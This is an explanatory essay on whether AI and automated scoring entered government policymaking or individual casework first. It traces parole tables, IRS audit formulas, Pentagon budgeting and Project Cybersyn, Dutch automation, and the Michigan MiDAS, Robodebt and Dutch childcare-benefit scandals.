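# Where AI enters government decisions first: policy and strategy, or routine casework

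## What counts as the top, the bottom and coming first

Artificial intelligence (AI) in government means software that predicts, classifies, recommends or writes text as part of public officials' work. Tax offices use it to answer taxpayers' questions, audit offices to pick out suspicious contracts, and ministries to sort replies to public consultations. To establish whether governments took up AI first in policymaking or in routine casework, we need to define those terms, because a good deal of government work falls between the two and "first" has several meanings.

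The top means decisions that set rules, budgets or priorities for everyone, and the analysis and drafting behind them. The bottom means decisions that apply existing rules to one person, household or firm. Casework is the handling of their individual files, and adjudication is the step in casework where a person or system decides what someone is entitled to or owes.

### One benefit, two kinds of decision

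Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps disabled adults in England and Wales with the extra costs of disability. About 4 million people qualified for it in April 2026. Claimants receive points according to how much difficulty they have with a list of everyday activities, and the points determine the award.

In 2025 the government proposed that claimants should need at least four points on a single activity to get the daily living part of PIP. That is a decision at the top, because one line of law applies to everybody who claims. In a Commons statement on 30 June 2025, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), the government narrowed the rule to new claims from November 2026 so that nobody already on PIP would lose it. The eligibility changes still lacked Parliament's support, and ministers set up the Timms Review to examine the whole benefit, with disabled people sharing the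 lead. Its final report calls for a reformed benefit with a new assessment, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026). Legislation should follow in 2027.

A decision at the bottom concerns one claimant. A health professional working for an outside firm assesses her and writes a report. A case manager at the department reads the report, her questionnaire and any other evidence, then decides whether she gets PIP, at what rate and for how long. If she disagrees, a different case manager reviews the claim. She can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

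AI is already used in the review of PIP's rules. The Timms Review asked the public for evidence in spring 2026 and received 38,713 responses, too many for a small team to read closely in a few weeks. The department used AI to extract themes from batches of responses, link each theme to the responses behind it, and count how often themes appeared together. Human reviewers interpreted the results and made the policy judgements. For the assessment of claims, the review's interim report promised only to consider what role AI might play. One benefit proves little about governments in general, but it shows that AI can enter policy work and casework at different speeds.

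American administrative law has a similar division. In The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr distinguish "regulating by robot", where an algorithm chooses which of many possible rules an agency writes into law, from "adjudicating by algorithm", where it decides an individual's claim or licence. They argue that existing US law has room for both. The main legal concern for rules is the doctrine that stops government from handing lawmaking power to outsiders, while for individual decisions it is due process, where courts weigh a procedure's error rate against the private interests at stake and the cost to the state.

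The top and the bottom refer to the kind of decision, not the level of government. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, sorted thirty American cases into federal, state and municipal, and found that federal bodies used AI mostly for surveillance, enforcement and regulatory oversight. Much enforcement ends in a decision about one person or firm, which counts as the bottom even when a federal agency makes it. A city council setting its budget is working at the top.

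The bottom also matters. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) starts from Michael Lipsky's 1980 argument that officials who deal with the public face to face end up making policy through their small choices about when a rule applies and how to read it. Their room to choose among lawful outcomes is called discretion, and much of the debate about AI in casework is over who will hold it.

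### The middle

A lot of government work, such as choosing which firms to inspect, managing staff and monitoring markets, neither sets a general rule nor settles anyone's claim. In *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts 200 government uses of AI into services, internal operations, oversight and policymaking. Its examples of such work include Portugal's Court of Audit, which is bringing in AI to find the public contracts that most need an audit, and Britain's tax authority, which uses software to score the recorded answers of people applying for junior jobs.

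Market surveillance works similarly. Bell (2021) describes ARTEMIS, a system the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses to look for serial insider traders. Software sifts the forms in which companies announce important events, a machine-learning algorithm flags events or market changes that warrant investigation, and an official reviews the output and decides what to do next. Choosing where to look belongs to the middle, while the inspection or investigation that follows is casework.

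It is easy to count the middle as part of the bottom, which makes the bottom look further ahead than it is. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* gives figures from a 2023 index, in which 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal government processes and only 33% to improve the design and implementation of policy. The gap is real, but it isn't between the bottom and the top, because "internal processes" includes hiring and invoices as well as claims, and "implementation" can include work close to casework.

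### A score from headquarters

Fraud scores are the hardest thing to classify as top or bottom. Risk scoring gives each case a number that estimates the chance of fraud, error or harm, usually so that officials can choose which cases to examine. Suppose a team at headquarters decides which data go into the score, which past cases count as fraud, and how high a score must be to trigger action. The software then scores one woman's housing claim, and her payment stops for six weeks while an official asks for her bank statements.

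The history of Dutch student grants suggests that automating casework belongs partly to the top and partly to the bottom. Grant officials once had enormous discretion. Bovens and Zouridis tell of a department head who saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Software moved that discretion to the people who turned the law into code, who had to choose definitions, settle vague terms and link one system to another. Their choices applied to every student at once, and they could be wrong. An administrative court rejected the designers' translation of the rules on travel expenses.

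The use of a score is best classified by what its output does to people. If the score only helps to fill an inspector's list, officials are using it in the middle. If it delays a payment or triggers a demand for documents, it affects a single case, and the use is at the bottom. Setting the cut-off is a decision at the top in both situations, even when a contractor's engineer makes it, because it binds everyone who claims. Whether anyone used AI to set the cut-off is a separate question. Machine learning blurs this somewhat, because a training procedure rather than an official sets how much each fact about a claimant counts.

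### Four kinds of technology

Governments have used four kinds of system that people call AI, and not everyone agrees about the oldest of them.

Software with fixed rules follows "if this, then that" instructions that a person has written in advance. Dutch speeding fines work this way: a camera records the number plate, and a driver who is 15 kilometres an hour over the limit gets a set fine whatever the circumstances. Such programs dominated AI research for decades, but the OECD says some people would no longer call them AI. For that reason, OECD analysts write in a note that Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued unlawful welfare debts, is better described as "an automated decision-making system".

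Statistical and machine-learned scores use records of past cases to estimate something about a new one. For instance, Sweden's employment service uses a tool that predicts a jobseeker's chance of finding work, which helps officials decide what support to offer. An official can see how each fact changed a simple score, but even specialists can find it difficult to explain a particular output when the scoring method is complex.

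Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are trained on text and can summarise, draft and answer questions. In France, an assistant named Albert helps civil servants search regulations and draft replies to citizens, and a person checks the final text. An LLM can help a caseworker answer one letter or a policy adviser summarise a thousand pages of evidence, so the same product may reach the top and bottom of government in the same month.

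AI agents use other software to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. When asked, a chatbot can draft a letter to a claimant about a missing payslip, but an agent could also check the file, send the letter, store the reply and update the record.

The result depends on what a researcher counts as AI. From 1986, the computer at the Dutch student-grant agency decided applications without any input from officials, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected. If fixed rules like these count as AI, this is a very strong example of AI in casework; otherwise it is only office automation.

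### Four tests of "first"

Earliest use is an obvious but weak test, because a single forgotten pilot can decide the result. Counting systems favours whichever part of government has more separate tasks to automate and keeps better lists. Old systems tend to drop off such lists. Officials told the OECD that long-standing tools may have become so ordinary that nobody thinks to report them. The share of staff who use AI is a better measure of daily habits, but it counts someone who tidies emails with a chatbot the same as someone who relies on one to refuse a claim.

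The remaining test is how much weight AI carries in the decision. Bovens and Zouridis's scale for the role of computers in a public agency also works well for a single system. The role is supportive where the computer records data and officials decide, leading where it assesses cases and people are only partly involved, and decisive where cases go through with no human involvement. Formal responsibility is a poor guide to where a system falls on this scale. By the early 1980s, Dutch grant officials were still formally responsible for each assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

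An invented ministry with 50 policy staff and 2,000 caseworkers shows how the tests can disagree.

| Test | Policy unit | Claims offices | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest use | Spending forecast, 2009 | Fraud score, 2014 | Top |
| Number of systems | 3 | 11 | Bottom |
| Share of staff who use AI | 40 of 50 (80%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) | Top |
| Weight in the decision | Analysts check and rewrite every draft | One system suspends payments without an official | Bottom |

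Counting users instead of shares would give 500 against 40 and reverse the result on staff use, but all of these answers would be correct.

Weight matters most to a claimant whose payment has stopped, and probably for questions of power too. It is also the hardest to measure, especially at the top. A suspended payment leaves a record in somebody's file, but if an AI summary of the evidence omits an awkward option, the omission may affect a rule for millions of people without anyone finding out, including the minister who read the summary.

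### Who gave the order

Where officials use AI and who told them to use it are separate questions. If a president orders agencies to speed up, and a benefits office buys a claims tool as a result, the order came from the top but the use is at the bottom. If a caseworker starts pasting letters into a chatbot without being told to, the use is also at the bottom. Both would appear in a survey simply as AI in casework.

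AI may well have been used first at the bottom even though the push to use it came from elsewhere. Dedyaev points to a series of executive orders from the Trump administration in 2025 that aimed to speed up the use of AI across the American public sector. Caseworkers did not initiate the older Dutch automation either. Bovens and Zouridis think a large agency automates in this way only when legal experts and system designers form a dominant coalition, backed by efficiency-minded managers.

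The source of the order matters because it affects who has to answer for the result. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. Publishing information does not meet that standard, because no forum has to examine it. A PIP claimant can take her case to a tribunal, and the minister who proposes the rules has to answer to Parliament.

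Power concentration means that fewer people come to control state decisions, whether they hold office or work for a supplier. In the Dutch agencies, a much smaller group of system and process designers replaced hundreds of case managers and took over their central role. Where a private supplier builds and runs the system, some of that control may pass from the government to the supplier.

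## Computers and scoring in government before machine learning, 1928 to 2002

Governments scored individual cases before they owned computers. Illinois began using a points table for parole in 1933, and by about 1970 the US tax agency had a statistical formula for picking returns to audit. Both were used at or near the bottom of the government hierarchy. The best-known attempts to use calculation at the top came after the parole table, when the Pentagon rebuilt its budget around formal analysis in the 1960s and Chile tried to manage its nationalised industry with help from a computer in Santiago. These methods were much simpler than machine learning, but they raised the question of who gains when governments use calculation to make decisions, and by 1976 social scientists were testing answers.

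### Parole by points

Parole is the release of a prisoner under supervision before his sentence ends. Illinois gave its parole board wide freedom to decide when to release prisoners, and newspapers accused the board of turning criminals loose. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thought statistics could help the board decide. For a report published in 1928, he studied the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons.

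Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, sets out the method. Burgess sorted the men by 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. For each category within a factor, he worked out what share of the men had broken their parole. A man earned one point for every category he belonged to that had a lower violation rate than parolees overall. Burgess then added up each man's points, grouped men with similar totals and calculated the violation rate for each group. His table for 1,000 of the men reads:

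| Points | Men | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

A board member considering a man with 12 points could see that about 15 in 100 men with that score had failed. Critics objected almost at once that giving every factor equal points ignored that some predicted better than others. Weighting seems to have mattered little in practice. When George Vold compared weighted and unweighted scores on Minnesota cases, both ranked the men in nearly the same order.

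Used for yes-or-no forecasts, the table would have reduced a parole board's errors by at most about 15%. About 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so a board that expected everyone to succeed would have been wrong 285 times. The board would have made the fewest errors by predicting failure only for the two lowest groups, where most men did fail. It would then have correctly identified 76 violators, wrongly predicted failure for 34 men and missed the other 209 violators, for 243 errors in all. Schuessler reports a similar calculation for 22 published tables, with an average reduction of 16%. The table's weakness was that most men scored in the middle. Still, a board doesn't have to make yes-or-no forecasts, and it is useful to know that only about four of the 208 men with the best scores failed.

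Illinois began using parole prediction in 1933. Burgess (1936) reports in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that an actuary gave the parole board a statement of the odds in every case. The board also had a psychiatrist's report and information about any job waiting for the prisoner, and it held a hearing with him. Burgess insisted that members use their own judgement, so the actuary's statement was advisory.

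The table may have changed some parole decisions. At one institution, violations were 40% below the forecast, and Burgess traced part of the drop to the board's choosing more men from the low-risk groups. The board might have chosen many of those men anyway, since it could read their criminal records without a table. After Burgess corrected for the selection, violations were still 18.8% below forecast, which he attributed partly to better supervision. Later research suggests that this gap, which Burgess counted as a success, could instead have come from an outdated table. Michael Hakeem checked a newer Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and again found fewer violations than forecast, whatever the men's scores, because conditions had changed since the table was made.

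The early statisticians also did not examine the choice of factors closely enough. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) points out that the list included race or nationality and a "social type" such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. Almost every factor was fixed by the time of sentencing. A prisoner's punishment record in prison counted, but learning a trade there would not have changed his score. Stevenson and Cox argue that the tool grew out of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and its belief in born criminals. Their evidence is mostly indirect, though Burgess did belong to the American Eugenics Society.

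The Russell Sage Foundation (1951) published a manual explaining the Illinois method so that other states could copy it, but Illinois remained the only state using such an instrument until the 1960s. The Prindle Institute counts four states using statistical models for parole in the 1980s and 26 by the 2000s.

### The tax audit formula

In 1960 staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still chose individual tax returns for audit by looking through them. They didn't get to every return, or agree on what to look for. In *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, John Hiniker, who worked at the agency, describes how programmers first turned the reviewers' rules of thumb into computer checks, which flagged far more returns than the agency could audit. The programmers then ranked returns by how many checks each one tripped, giving every check equal weight, much as Burgess had done with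 his factors.

The IRS eventually settled on discriminant analysis, a technique from the 1930s that combines many measurements into one score to separate two groups. The technique needed examples of honest and faulty returns. Returns that auditors already found suspicious would have been a skewed sample, so the IRS used intensive audits of randomly selected returns. Analysts put returns that needed little or no correction in one group and returns that needed a large tax increase in the other.

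The analysts then went through the return line by line. In an invented example of Hiniker's, 20% of the large-increase group report between $201 and $225 on a certain line, against 8% of the other group. The analysts multiply the ratio of these shares, 2.5, by a weight of 2.0, which allows for the line's overlap with other lines, and the taxpayer gets 5 points. Someone who reports more than $450 on the same line gets only 0.4 points. The computer adds up the points for the ten to fifteen lines that best distinguish the two groups, using a different formula for each class of taxpayer.

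To test the formula, the agency took 13,000 returns from an earlier year and used each method to pick the 10% most in need of audit. It audited every return picked, and the formula was best at finding large errors. Hiniker dates full use to 1971, while *The IRS Is Watching You*, an article on a statistics training site, says the switch to statistical modelling came in 1969. Both could be right if the agency phased the formula in.

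The formula fell between policy and casework, because a high score only sent a tax return to a person for review. *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that staff called classifiers examined the high-scoring returns, including attachments the computer could not read, and decided which returns needed an audit.

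But some of the choices inside the formula were policy. The analysts had found no distinctive pattern among people who overpaid, so they left those people out when building the formula. Administrators later found this politically unacceptable and had overpayments counted as errors too, which made the formula somewhat less accurate. The IRS also tried a single formula for all taxpayers. It would have sent auditors mainly to people with high incomes, whose returns take longer to audit and need scarcer accounting skills, and left nearly everyone else alone. The IRS kept separate classes instead. A taxpayer's chance of an audit therefore depended partly on decisions about fairness and staffing that applied to millions of people.

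The scores were also less accurate than the agency had supposed. Hoffman, Joel and Pearl (1979), in *Resource Requirements and Allocations in IRS' Audit Division*, compared the ranking by score with the ranking by actual error on randomly audited returns. Across the eight classes of returns tested, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match. Among the high-scoring returns the agency planned to audit, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.43. Some drop is normal when looking only at the top of a ranking, and a rough ranking can still work better than reading returns by hand.

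In 1997 the formula was still the agency's primary way of choosing returns to audit, according to IRS's *Examination Coverage* (1997). A later report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA, found that one large division used it for most of its selections, even though the division's own projects had shown that returns with large combined losses were more productive to audit.

### The Pentagon's programme budgets

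Before 1961 the US Army, Navy and Air Force each drew up a budget under headings such as personnel and procurement. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary that year, wanted to see what the money was for. His comptroller Charles Hitch, an economist from the research institute RAND, introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, which grouped spending by purpose and projected costs several years ahead. It listed Air Force bombers and Navy missile submarines together as ways of deterring a Soviet attack, so McNamara's analysts could compare how much each would add to deterrence for the next billion dollars.

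Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, and his colleague Wayne Smith estimated in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30% of the Soviet Union's population and destroy about three-quarters of its industry. Twice as many would kill 39% and destroy hardly any more industry, so the second 400 added very little as a deterrent.

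This kind of analysis affected decisions. McNamara cancelled the Skybolt missile, held back the B-70 bomber and resisted Air Force requests for many more land-based missiles, though bargaining with Congress and the services also shaped the totals. It had far less influence on the war in Vietnam, as Enthoven and Smith acknowledged. Computers helped with the costing, but most of the work was people arguing over tables, so programme budgeting is only loosely an ancestor of AI in policymaking.

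In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian departments to adopt the system. Many had too few analysts and no agreed measure of what their programmes achieved, and Congress kept voting money under the old headings. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. The political scientist Allen Schick argued in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) that the system failed because it never became part of how officials in civilian departments routinely put a budget together. The Pentagon had already built it into its budgeting and kept it, with changes, into the next century.

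### Project Cybersyn

In Chile, Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising firms faster than it could learn to run them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help managing them. Eden Medina tells the story in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

Telex machines, which sent typed messages over a network, linked factories to Santiago. Firms reported figures such as output, raw materials and absenteeism, and a program on a mainframe computer looked for changes too large to be due to chance. It was supposed to warn the factory first. If the factory did not solve the problem within a set time, the warning would go up a level, and then perhaps another. Beer meant this to protect local freedom, and he hoped workers would help to build the models of their own plants. In practice engineers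 did most of the modelling, usually with managers. The team also built a simulator of the economy, which stayed experimental, and a futuristic operations room with seven chairs, which remained a prototype.

The network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners and other businesses went on strike to bring the government down. Officials used the telexes to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks could still move. Exchanging messages quickly clearly helped them respond, but the statistical software contributed little. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended both the government and the project.

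### Who was supposed to gain

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also studied organisations, placed decisions on a range from programmed to non-programmed. Programmed decisions are repetitive enough for an organisation to have a set procedure, while non-programmed ones are new, badly structured or unusually important. Programmed decisions loosely resemble casework, and non-programmed ones policymaking, but there are exceptions. Raising a benefit each year in line with prices is a routine policy decision, while an unusual family situation can give a caseworker a problem no manual covers. Simon thought computers would be technically capable of every job in an organisation well within 25 years, which was much too early.

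In *Management in the 1980's* (1958), Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted how computers would change the organisation of large companies. Senior managers, who had delegated control when they lacked the information to use it, would take it back. Many middle managers' jobs would become more routine and lose status, and a small group at the top would do more of the planning and innovating. They compared the shape of the new organisation chart to a football balanced on a church bell.

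American city governments were a good place to test who gains power from computers, because by the mid-1970s many had used computers for years and they distributed power in different ways. *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer, reports the results of such a test. In 1976 their research group studied 42 cities of more than 50,000 people, selected to vary in how they managed computing. Researchers visited each city, interviewed officials and gave questionnaires to people who used computers or computer-made reports. They compared four possibilities: power would go to technical experts, go to top managers acting for the organisation as a whole, spread among many groups, or go to whoever was already powerful.

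The last of these fitted best. Computing mostly reinforced the existing distribution of power, because the people in control decided which systems the city bought and whose questions the reports covered. It tended to benefit the mayor or city manager where one was dominant, and the departments where they held power. On this evidence, Leavitt and Whisler were right about places where the centre was already strong, but their prediction did not hold everywhere.

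The study relied heavily on what officials said about influence, covered one country and could not show how the same cities would have developed without computers. Its finding still fits the Pentagon fairly well, since Congress had strengthened the defence secretary's authority over the services in 1958, three years before McNamara arrived with his analysts. The finding is also relevant to current fears that leaders could use automated agencies to tighten their control.

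### How discretion left the Dutch caseworker

The American study was about which officials gained influence. Bovens and Zouridis traced how caseworkers' discretion changed as Dutch agencies automated over more than thirty years. They describe three forms of bureaucracy: street-level, screen-level and system-level.

The student grants office began as a street-level bureaucracy. Its officials knew many of the students, phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

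Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first only stored information and printed letters. Even this put pressure on officials to standardise their judgements. Standard letters required standard types of decision. To sort students into those types, officials had to assess them in a standard way, so the application forms had to collect the same facts from everyone. Each step the office automated forced it to formalise the step before. Growing numbers of applicants also pushed the office to standardise.

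By the 1980s the office was a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law specified the assessment in great detail, and staff who typed in forms replaced the officials who had allocated grants. Students complained, and the typists disliked the conveyor-belt work. A reorganisation around 1996 began the move to the system level. Applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the agency connected its computers to tax and municipal records. The remaining staff mostly maintained the systems, answered questions or dealt with objections.

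Dutch traffic fines changed much faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. Then the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and set up a central collection agency with a new computer system. Under the old system, a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing might have got a smaller fine, but the new law did not allow this reduction. At first the penalty notice didn't give the agency's phone number.

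In both cases, legislators removed some of the discretion by writing more detailed laws, and system designers decided what those laws left open. Even linking two systems could force a policy choice. If the grants office takes income data from the tax office, it is efficient for both to define income the same way, but a new definition can change who gets a grant. Bovens and Zouridis found that politicians had approved the new rules and paid for the computers but had never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of bureaucracy.

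Automation had benefits. A computer can't be swayed by seeing a student arrive by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that decisions followed the law more closely when software supported the whole process. Most errors in that research occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials trusted it too much, an early example of what people now call automation bias. Automation left people with unusual circumstances worse off. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add that officials with different moral outlooks can correct one another and question bad instructions, which is harder if identical systems do the work.

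Two agencies cannot represent all of government. Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large offices that make thousands of similar legal decisions, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

### Why scoring lasted longer

Scoring and automated casework lasted better than the ambitious systems built for policy and strategy, but that doesn't quite settle which came first. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built a statistical model of his country's economy to compare policies in 1936, only three years after Illinois adopted its parole table. Finance ministries have long used economic models, but casework systems were more widely used in daily work.

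Computers and scoring suited routine casework better than policy largely because casework repeats. A tax office sees millions of returns a year and can audit a random sample to find out whether its scoring formula works. A five-year defence plan can be tried only once, and there is no second country on which to test the alternative. The form of the law also mattered. Bovens and Zouridis note that rules in an "if this, then that" form translate easily into software, whereas laws that tell an official to weigh several interests do not. Rules for benefits and fines often take the first form. Budgets and war plans involve disputes about goals, which better arithmetic doesn't resolve.

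The systems at the top of government also depended more on particular leaders. Programme budgeting survived at the Pentagon because it helped successive secretaries control the armed services, but it faded in civilian departments, where it didn't fit the way Congress voted money. Chile's project is weaker evidence about whether such systems can last, because the coup ended it before its designers could find out whether the software improved the running of any factory.

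## Automated benefits and fraud systems, 2010 to 2020, and what courts and inquiries found

In the 2010s several governments let software act on cases rather than only select files for officials to read. Michigan used it to accuse people of fraud, Australia to bill them for debts, and South Africa to refuse them a grant. Courts and public inquiries later examined these systems and two from the Netherlands. Because they could demand internal documents and question officials, their findings show in unusual detail who ordered the software and who objected.

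| System | Method | Who approved it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan: fraud findings on unemployment benefit (MiDAS), from 2013 | Mostly fixed rules | Leaders of the state unemployment agency | Agency stopped software-only findings in 2015 |
| Australia: welfare debts (Robodebt), from 2015 | Fixed rule | A minister, then a Cabinet committee | Government stopped it in 2019 |
| Netherlands: childcare benefit, from 2013 | Machine-learned score and a strict repayment rule | Tax authority managers, during a ministerial drive against fraud | Government resigned in 2021 |
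| Netherlands: neighbourhood fraud checks (SyRI), from 2014 | Undisclosed | Parliament, on a minister's proposal | Court struck down the law in 2020 |
| South Africa: Social Relief of Distress grant, from 2020 | Fixed rule | Social development minister, with the finance minister's agreement | Appeal pending |

All five belong at the bottom of government, but caseworkers chose none of them. Only the Dutch childcare system definitely used machine learning.

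### How a fraud score works

To build a fraud score, an agency gathers claims that its investigators have already checked and labels each one correct or wrong. Developers then choose the features, meaning the facts about a claimant that the software may use. In Rotterdam these included people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke, according to *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that were more common among the wrong claims and turns them into a formula that gives each new claim a score, often between 0 and 1. Claims that score above a chosen threshold go to an official, who is supposed to check them before anything happens to the claimant.

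Suppose an agency runs 100,000 claims through such a model, and 2,000 of them are wrong. The model flags 1,200 of the wrong claims (60%) and 4,900 of the 98,000 correct ones (only 5%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,100 | 93,900 | 100,000 |

About four in five of the people flagged (4,900 out of 6,100) did nothing wrong, because the 5% error rate applies to a group 49 times as large as the group with wrong claims. The model is still useful. If officials checked 6,100 claims at random, they would expect to find about 122 wrong ones, about a tenth of the 1,200 found with the model.

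Whether this level of accuracy is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an official spends ten minutes on the file and closes it, four false alarms in five may be acceptable. If the agency stops the payment before investigating, 4,900 households lose income so that it can catch 1,200 errors, some of them honest mistakes.

The past cases used to train a model can also be misleading. The US tax agency used random audits, but benefit agencies have often used claims their investigators found suspicious. If investigators looked harder at one group, they found more errors there, and a model trained on those cases will flag that group more often. Claims picked for investigation also contain far more errors than ordinary claims, so a score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance that something is wrong.

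### False debts in Michigan and Australia

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court recounted claimants' allegations that MiDAS spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so someone who had worked only in January could appear to have hidden wages in March. The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't reply within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, in addition to repayment of the benefit itself.

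The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud. The agency's later review of its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 found that 85% of the about 40,000 made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff took some part. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, although staff probably saw different kinds of cases. Even so, it was a poor safeguard if nearly half of those findings were still wrong.

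Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing findings by software alone later that year. It agreed to the review and to refunds in a settlement in early 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people who had lost wages or tax refunds could seek damages from the state for violating their rights, and a US$20 million settlement followed, nine years after the system started.

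Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on income averaging. Benefit claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a yearly total. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software spread this total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. During the 13 fortnights without work she claims benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. With earnings of A$1,000 she would have been due only A$50, so the software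 calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

She could clear herself by proving what she had earned and when, but the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, and the agency left her to find the old payslips. If she couldn't show that the average was wrong, it demanded the money. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The minister Bill Shorten put the number of victims at 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000.

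Officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, developed the idea in late 2014. That November, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, received legal advice that averaging did not accord with the legislation. The lawyers' magazine LSJ reports that the public inquiry found no evidence that Human Services heard about this advice at the time. Early in 2015, though, Social Services repeatedly told Human Services that the law might need changing. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a document that mentioned this possibility and authorised officials to keep developing the proposal. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. It was expected to save A$1.7 billion, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

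Ministers made the decisive choice without all the facts. The proposal that went to the Cabinet committee did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials in the other department while they were preparing the proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. But Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why new legislation was no longer considered necessary.

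After heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the investigation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Some claimants won at a tribunal, but those decisions were private and the government did not appeal, so it could cancel their debts and keep averaging everyone else's income.

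In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the income averaging broke social security law. That November, five years after the first legal warning, the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income. In 2020 it cancelled the debts and settled a class action, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

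### Childcare benefits and SyRI in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance in advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but did not learn why they had scored high, and so couldn't easily tell whether the suspicion was justified.

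The worst harm came after a family was suspected. The authority often stopped the allowance, and it read the law so strictly that parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Investigators also pursued groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency, so it is hard to say how many families would have been spared without the model.

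According to the Pulitzer Center, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, and most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty.

The pressure to be strict came from politicians. In 2013 a television report about Bulgarians fraudulently collecting Dutch allowances caused an outcry, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a ministerial committee on fighting fraud. A lawyer inside the tax authority advised her managers in March 2017 that a group of parents deserved compensation, but they didn't act on it. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of those parents that August, but the country's highest administrative court kept accepting the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

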